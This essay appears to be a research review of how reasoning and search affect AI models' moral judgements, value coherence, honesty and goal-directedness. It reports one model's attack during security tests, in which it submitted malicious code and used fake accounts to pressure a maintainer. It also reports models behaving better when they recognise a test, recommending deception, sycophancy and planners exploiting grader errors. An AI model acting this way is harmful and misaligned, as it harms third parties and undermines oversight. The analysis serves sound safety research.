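With reasoning off, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21. The disputed scenarios included pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley, which only Gemini approved. Agreement can be measured by how many of the ten possible pairs of models gave the same verdict, which is six in a 4–1 split and four in a 3–2 split. On the disputed scenarios, the average rose from 5.4 agreeing pairs with reasoning off to 6.7 with it on. Agreement rose on 10 of these scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7.

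A shift this large would occur by chance about 2.6 per cent of the time, but Madur made around 20 comparisons, and the result is not significant after correcting for that. Madur's selection of disputed scenarios also favours this result, because they were the ones on which the models disagreed when reasoning was off. If some of those disagreements were accidental, asking again would tend to bring the models closer even without reasoning. Where all the models had agreed, agreement could only fall, and in four of those scenarios one model came to disagree with the rest.

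Reasoning also seemed to make some models treat different people more alike. Madur used ten sets of three scenarios that differed in who was involved. DeepSeek gave mixed verdicts in three sets with reasoning off and one with it on, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. Not every mixed verdict is a fault, since the people may differ in a relevant way, such as need. With reasoning off, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent with hungry children for stealing from a supermarket, but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay.

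### Stated reasons and the wording of the question

A change of framework matters less than it might because the framework does not predict what a model chooses. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' justifications on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development and found that the dilemma mattered more than the grade, which did not determine the action. Models almost always broke the rule in the trolley case and almost always followed it in a case about a doctor. The reasons models give also depend on the dilemma. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models' written reasoning about trolley dilemmas was generally more deontological, but that more capable models reasoned from outcomes when the two groups differed in size.

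The wording of a question can affect a model's verdict more than reasoning does. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) followed up a 2025 report that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. Himmelreich compared two models that reason with two that don't, so differences other than reasoning could also affect the results.

When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" in the trolley problem, it gave the utilitarian answer 14 per cent of the time and mostly refused or avoided the question. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 per cent of the time, and the other three models gave it at least 97 per cent of the time. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning makes answers to the trolley problem more decisive but not more utilitarian.

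The footbridge case was less clear. When the question described the scene in full, the two reasoning models approved of pushing the stranger 43 and 71 per cent of the time, while the two non-reasoning models never did. But when Himmelreich asked whether pushing was permissible, GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, approved 92 per cent of the time, more than either reasoning model.

GPT-4o's rate of utilitarian answers to the original trolley question fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days, with the same model version and prompt. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the systems around the model. Changes of a few per cent between reasoning modes, like those Madur found, are therefore hard to interpret without repeating the tests and trying several wordings.

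### Value ladders

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models have coherent values, which become more coherent as models grow. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and showed that a utility function could represent the choices. The choices were also largely transitive, so a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C.

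*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) objects that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. A model that prefers one outcome to another should normally keep that preference when the preferred outcome gets better.

To test this, they turned 100 of the outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues into value ladders. Each ladder has seven versions of an outcome, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. For example, a recession ladder might run from a very deep recession to a very mild one. They kept only ladders whose intended order GPT-5.5 could recover exactly.

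The model then chose between each rung and each of 30 outcomes from outside the ladder. It made each choice 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half of the trials. A rung's win rate against an outcome is the share of those trials in which the model chose the rung. Each ladder gives a curve of seven win rates for each outcome, and the curve is monotone if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next.

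Suppose the seven win rates are

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

This curve passes. The curve would fail if the fifth figure were 0.45, because the model would then have chosen the fifth rung in 9 of 20 trials and the worse fourth rung in 10. A model's monotonicity score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass.

The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning both on and off. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend, meaning that better rungs won more often.

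| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

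Reasoning raised monotonicity in five of the six models, with large gains in the three sizes of GPT-5.4 and small ones in Opus and Nemotron. GLM-4.5 became less consistent.

These results challenge the findings of Mazeika and colleagues in two ways. First, even the best score was well below 100 per cent, so a ranking fitted to one set of outcomes may not extend reliably to slightly different ones. Second, larger models were not always more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Ministral, which has about 3 billion parameters, scored 58.2 per cent without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

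But the models did not choose at random, since knowing the rung helped predict choices that the researchers had held back from the analysis on about 95 per cent of the ladders. A utility function can therefore still describe a model's effective values, even though it mispredicts some choices.

### What reasoning does to a preference

Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning reveals values that a model already has but doesn't apply consistently when it answers immediately. They point out that reasoning helped most on subjects where models were already fairly consistent. GPT-5.4's score rose from 56 to 90 per cent on life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion. They argue that if reasoning built consistency from nothing, the gain should be greatest where consistency is lowest.

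Only one ladder was about religion, though, and only four were about life and species. The comparison between model sizes also suggests the opposite pattern, since GPT-5.4 Nano was the least consistent of the three models and gained the most.

Reasoning might instead construct a preference on the spot. A model could write down a principle, such as putting lives before money, and apply it to the choice. If it wrote the same principle each time, its choices would become more consistent even if its fast policy had no such ranking. Higher monotonicity alone doesn't show whether reasoning constructed a preference or revealed an existing one. Himmelreich similarly leaves open whether a model has a stable disposition to give utilitarian answers or constructs each answer in context.

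A simpler possibility is that reasoning helps a model identify which version of an outcome is better. The models could usually do this without reasoning when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly. GPT-5.4 Nano chose the better version 95.8 per cent of the time with reasoning off and 98.5 per cent with it on. But the main test never paired two versions of the same outcome. A model might have to compare a mild recession with an unrelated outcome, and reasoning could help it account for how mild the recession was.

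Some of the rise may also come from more decisive answers. A model that rejects all seven rungs in every trial produces a curve of seven zeros, which passes because it never falls. If reasoning pushes win rates towards 0 or 1, more curves will be flat and fewer will contain small accidental dips. The last two columns of the table fit this explanation, because the share of curves with a clear upward trend fell in all six models when reasoning was on. Opus 4.6 had the highest monotonicity score with reasoning on and the lowest share of clear trends, and its average win rates changed little from rung to rung.

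A flat curve can still reflect a real preference. For example, someone might prefer any recession, however deep, to a war. Reasoning could make such priorities firmer without changing how the model ranks the rungs.

The instructions also differed between modes. Ajayi and colleagues told the models to respond with only "A" or "B" when reasoning was off, and to take their time and reason through the question when it was on. Some of the effect may therefore come from the instructions rather than the reasoning.

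### Reasoning and honest advice

An experiment on honesty suggests that telling a model to reason can have an effect by itself. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and telling the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers compared answers that models were forced to give immediately with answers given after up to 64 sentences of reasoning.

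When forced to answer at once, the models favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time. Reasoning made several model families more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased honesty more. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the length of the reasoning made almost no difference. In some cases, the instruction to reason was enough to make a model favour honesty before it had written any reasoning. People, by contrast, tend to become more honest under time pressure.

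Yuan and colleagues doubt that the arguments in the reasoning fully explain the change. They removed the conclusion from samples of reasoning and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the recommendation. It identified about 97 per cent of the samples that led to honest recommendations but only 53 per cent of those that led to deceptive ones. Half of the samples led to deception, so these figures imply that Gemini's predictions of deception were right about 95 per cent of the time. The reasoning therefore contained useful information, but in nearly half of the deceptive cases it was not enough for Gemini to predict the deception.

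The researchers suggest that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones, so a model that moves through many internal states while reasoning tends to settle on an honest answer. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer and adding noise to the activations each reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

Part of this pattern would appear in any model that is usually honest. If a model answered at random and chose honesty 80 per cent of the time, a second attempt would reverse 80 per cent of its deceptive answers and only 20 per cent of its honest ones. But such a model would not become more honest overall, so the general rise needs another explanation.

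Reasoning also led different models to switch to honesty in different dilemmas. On average, only about 17 per cent of the dilemmas in which either of two models switched were ones in which both did. If reasoning had produced a generally persuasive argument for honesty, the overlap should have been greater. The result fits better with reasoning moving each model towards its own usual answer, which is closer to revealing an existing preference than to constructing one.

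Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning also generally made models' final decisions less sycophantic, meaning less prone to telling users what they want to hear. In some cases, models still agreed with the user and justified this with calculation errors or one-sided arguments. In three open-weight models, the tendency to agree changed during reasoning, so their answers were not fully settled when they read the question.

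### Judgement and conduct

Most of this evidence concerns models' stated judgements about actions, not their behaviour. Yuan and colleagues measured whether a model recommended deception to a user, and they note that this does not show how the model would act under stress. A model could, for example, recommend honesty in a dilemma and still hide a mistake in its own work.

Test awareness may also confound comparisons of conduct with reasoning on and off. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models were consistently more likely to recognise that they were being tested when reasoning was on. If a model behaves better with reasoning on, it may be because it has recognised the test, and the improvement might then disappear in ordinary use.

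The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that during its cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of the incident, the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

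The gap between how Mythos 5 acted and how it judged when asked doesn't compare reasoning on with reasoning off, because the model reasoned in writing as it attacked. It often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The gap therefore doesn't show that its fast policy had worse values than its reasoning. The model may have failed to apply a judgement it could make when asked, or it may have put finishing the task ahead of avoiding harm.

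Anthropic identified two kinds of fault in its assessment of incidents involving Claude models. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude dismissed or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. More reasoning could correct the first fault if the model used it to recheck the evidence, or make it worse if the model used it to explain the evidence away.

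## Tests for which pathway carries a system's values

Watching Claude Mythos 5 attack more targets in simulations would not show whether its values or faulty reasoning caused the attacks. Researchers face the same problem with any system that combines a fast policy with search. They also disagree about which part should hold the system's values.

### Planners, graders and learned objectives

Millidge thinks that direct and amortised optimisers need different methods of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. A direct optimiser's safety depends on its objective, while an amortised optimiser's safety also depends on the choice of training data. Millidge expects advanced systems to be mainly amortised, with some direct optimisation, and thinks this would make them safer because they would seldom depart far from past behaviour. Critics replied that learning from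 examples doesn't make a system benign, and that people can build a planner on top of an amortised model.

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against a common design for planning systems, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest score. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. Some plans will score highly only because the grader's predictions are wrong. The actor's aim gives it a reason to look for these plans even if they produce few diamonds, and a better search will find more of them.

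Turner compares two schoolchildren. One cares only about what his mother would judge to be hard work, so he can gain by deceiving her. The other cares about working hard and has no such motive. Turner doesn't object to planning in general, or to using a grader only to provide rewards during training. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best isn't searching all possible plans for the one that would seem best.

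Critics answered that it may be just as hard to train a system like the second child. If trainers mistakenly reward pictures of diamonds, the system may come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them just as strongly. To prevent this, the trainers would have to judge its plans accurately, as a good grader must. A defender of Turner's view replied that the grader design needs both an actor with the intended motive and a grader that the actor can't fool, while the alternative needs only the right motive. The two sides eventually agreed that neither design was obviously better, though the defender still preferred the alternative. In a small version of Turner's problem, a planner added to the robot-control system MR.Q chose actions that the system's evaluator overrated.

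Training might also produce a mesa-optimiser, whose internal search has an objective that nobody wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this the mesa-objective and distinguishes it from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the system's actions. Effective values are close to the behavioural objective, and a system can have them without searching.

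Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when training might produce an internal search. Training has P units of optimisation to spend, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training spends f(x) units to build a search that contributes x units in every situation, and divides the rest among habits for the N situations. Each situation then receives

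(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of search takes 100 units to build. With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone provide 100 units for each, while search alone provides 10. With 1,000 kinds of situation, habits provide only 1 unit for each, and search still provides 10. The model therefore suggests that varied environments favour search. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on running time to favour habits.

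### Why only conflicts are informative

A fast policy that has learned to copy a search will usually make the same choices as the search in familiar situations, so its behaviour there doesn't show which of the two carries the system's values. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about people, whose actions may come from habit, goal-directed control or both. An informative test needs situations in which the policy and the search favour different actions.

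Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and only a maze with blue doors and red objects would show which.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

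The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system stays capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in that setting. If an agent can't reach the coin, its failure reveals little about whether getting the coin is its goal, just as KataGo's losses on rings don't show that its goal is to lose.

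### Varying the search budget

The simplest test is to give a system the same decisions at several search budgets without changing its weights. If its choices change, its fast policy and its search rank the actions differently. If its choices stay the same, the policy and the search may agree, or the search may never have considered the alternative.

A change of action still doesn't prove a difference in values, because a longer search may just predict the consequences better. Researchers can make this explanation less likely by using decisions whose consequences are already clear. For example, they could tell the driver exactly how long each route takes and which one passes the school. If the driver still chose differently after more thought, better predictions probably wouldn't be the reason.

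More search doesn't necessarily bring a system closer to its designers' goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the reward model used in planning is biased, a better model of the world can make the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. Errors in a learned model of the environment can also change which action the system chooses, as they probably do when MuZero searches for too long. Repeating the test with the real environment instead of the learned model would help rule out these errors as the cause.

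### Pairing a policy with an evaluator for another goal

Researchers can also create a conflict by combining a policy trained for one goal with an evaluator trained for another. If the system pursues the policy's goal on a small search budget and the evaluator's on a large one, the budget determines which goal prevails. If it pursues the policy's goal at every budget, the search may consider too few options for the evaluator's ranking to affect the choice. If it pursues neither goal, the two parts may work badly together. Researchers could check for this by pairing a policy and an evaluator trained separately for the same goal.

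Langosco and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in a CoinRun agent they had trained in the ordinary way. The agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave much higher values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there.

The researchers then replaced the solid wall at the end with one that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there. Instead of the intended goal of reaching the coin, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

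The critic has no influence on the agent's actions after training, so this experiment shows only what happens without search. A natural extension would let the agent simulate a few moves and use the critic to score the results. The agent would stay near the wall if it followed the critic's ranking and pass through if it followed the actor's.

### When the evaluator overtakes the habit

In a search like AlphaZero's, the formula for visit shares can predict the budget at which the evaluator's preference should prevail. The following derivation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose there are two actions. The habitual one has a prior of p, which is more than one half, and a value of q₁. The other has a prior of 1 − p and a higher value, q₂, and the difference between the values is D. The formula gives each action a weight of λ × prior / (α − value). Setting both weights to one half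 gives

α − q₁ = 2λp

α − q₂ = 2λ(1 − p)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives D = 2λ(2p − 1), so the weights are equal when

λ = D / (2(2p − 1))

In the earlier AlphaZero example, p was 0.9 and D was 0.1, so λ must be 0.0625, which it reaches at about 250 visits when the constant c is 1. For larger searches, λ is close to c/√N, where N is the number of visits, so the switching point is approximately

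N ≈ [2c(2p − 1) / D]²

The table shows the switching point in visits, calculated without this approximation.

| Prior on the habitual action | D = 0.5 | D = 0.1 | D = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | from the start | 12 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 250 | 6,400 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 380 | 9,600 |

The lower the switching point, the sooner the evaluator overrides the habit. With a prior of 0.9 and a budget of 1,600 visits, the evaluator would determine the choice if the values differed by 0.1, but the habit would if they differed by only 0.02. The same system can therefore follow its evaluator on important choices and its habits on minor ones. The strength of the habit matters less than the difference in values, because raising the prior from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the switching point by only about half.

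These figures assume that the search already has both values. Grill and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, warn that the search needs many simulations before it tries some actions even once.

Suppose the habitual action has a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.5, the alternative has a value of 0.6, and the search gives untried actions a value of 0. The search would first try the alternative after about 2,700 visits, and the two actions would have equal visit counts only after about 5,400 visits, rather than 380. A strong habit can therefore delay the switch mainly by keeping the search from trying the alternative. The prior also guides the search further down the tree, so a real system may switch even later.

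### Changing what an outcome is worth

Researchers can also give an AI system a revaluation test without retraining its network. If the system adapts only when search is on, the search is using the new value. If it doesn't adapt even with search on, old values stored in its evaluator or prior may still determine its choices, as they probably did when MuZero failed a similar test. If it adapts with search off, its fast policy can respond to the new value directly, or the system may be searching inside the network.

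Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues works much like a revaluation test. They rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then tested the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Its policy seems to have learned to value keys for themselves.

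A system can pass a revaluation test without planning if it has learned a separate habit for each value that the outcome might have. It can also pass by storing only a prediction of what usually follows each action, then combining that prediction with the outcome's new value. *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews systems that do this. Researchers can expose this shortcut by changing where an action leads instead of what the outcome is worth, because the stored prediction will then be wrong.

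The amount of training also affects the result, as it did with Adams's rats. An agent that passes the test early in training might fail it later, so researchers should test it at several stages.

### Altering one internal representation

If a network represents its goal internally, researchers may be able to change the goal by changing the representation. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed aligning a system by finding its internal search process and its internal concept of the intended goal, then directing the search at that concept. But a search that takes its candidate plans from a policy prior would still draw on habits formed for the old goal, so changing the goal alone might not be enough.

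In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) altered goal representations in a policy with no separate search. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the two routes split correctly predicted its choice in 82 per cent of mazes, while always guessing the cheese was right in 71 per cent. The network therefore seems to have more than one goal, with the layout of the maze affecting which one it pursues.

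About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, the swap changed the most likely move where the routes split in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap changed that move in only 11 per cent. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 could also draw the agent to some new locations, but not all. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also track it in other ways.

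These edits changed where the network represented the cheese, but not the value it placed on reaching it. They show that a fast policy can contain goals that researchers can redirect, but they don't explain why the network sometimes goes to the corner instead. An edit that reversed the choice between cheese and corner without changing the represented location of either would be better evidence about values. In a system that also searches, researchers could test such an edit with search on and off. If it changed the choice only with search on, it probably acted through the evaluator.

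The method doesn't always find a goal to redirect. *Searching for Goals* describes a similar attempt on an agent with 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. Probes could predict what the agent seemed to be aiming for, but no better than probes that read the game's state directly, and steering with the resulting vectors didn't change the agent's goal.

Changing the weights worked better. The experimenters trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original perform as well as a retrained copy. The experimenters think this strengthened the agent's existing reflexes, and they found no sign of long-range reasoning that they could redirect toward a new goal.

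### Applying the tests to language models

Language models usually have no separate evaluator to remove or replace, because the same weights propose an action, judge it and write the reasoning. Researchers can still compare the answers a model gives when forced to respond immediately with those it gives after different amounts of reasoning. But forcing an immediate answer removes only the written reasoning. The network may still look ahead within a single forward pass, as Leela Chess Zero's policy network does, so the answer may not reflect habit alone.

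In some arrangements, a language model writes several answers and a separate network, the reward model, selects the one it scores highest. The language model is the fast policy, and the number of answers is the search budget. Suppose the reward model always scores one option highest, but the language model produces that option only 10 per cent of the time. Seven independent answers have a 52 per cent chance of including it. If the language model produces it only 1 per cent of the time, reaching even odds takes 69 answers. Unlike in AlphaZero's search, the margin by which the option outscores the others doesn't affect its chance of being selected. Researchers could use this arrangement to pair a language model with a reward model trained for a different goal.

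*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes two ways to run a revaluation test on an AI agent. The experimenter can tell the agent that an outcome is now worthless, or silently set the outcome's reward to zero. The silent change can't affect the agent's choices until the agent experiences it, so this version of the test also measures how quickly the agent learns.

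Telling the agent is closer to a true revaluation test, but a language model has read many descriptions of how people respond to such news and may just reproduce them. Schulz and Scheuber propose checking for this by showing the same text to models from other developers and asking them to predict the response. They tried this on an earlier study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about trauma and lower again after relaxation texts. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the scores could reflect either an anxious state or a continuation of familiar text.

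A response learned from text can still be part of a model's effective values if it predicts what the model does. But the model might respond differently when it discovers a change through its own actions instead of reading about it. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study by Olsson and Phelps, who taught people to fear a face in three ways. Some received a shock after seeing the face, some watched this happen to someone else, and the rest only heard that a shock would follow. All three groups showed similar fear when the face was clearly visible. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, those who had only heard about the shock no longer responded.

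For preferences that training has built into the weights, Schulz and Scheuber suggest taking a copy of the model without that training and putting the training examples, or a written account of the training, in its prompt. If the copy's choices change in the same way, this doesn't show that training did more than a description would. If they don't, but the copy can use such descriptions in other tasks, training produced something that the description didn't.

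Combining the tests could help show whether a language model plans within a single pass. Researchers could tell the model that an outcome has a new value, force an immediate answer, and then block the internal connections that carry information about later steps. If the answer reflected the new value only while those connections were intact, the model would probably be applying that value through look-ahead rather than habit. Researchers would first need to find those connections, as Jenner and colleagues did for chess, and check that blocking them didn't damage the model's other abilities.
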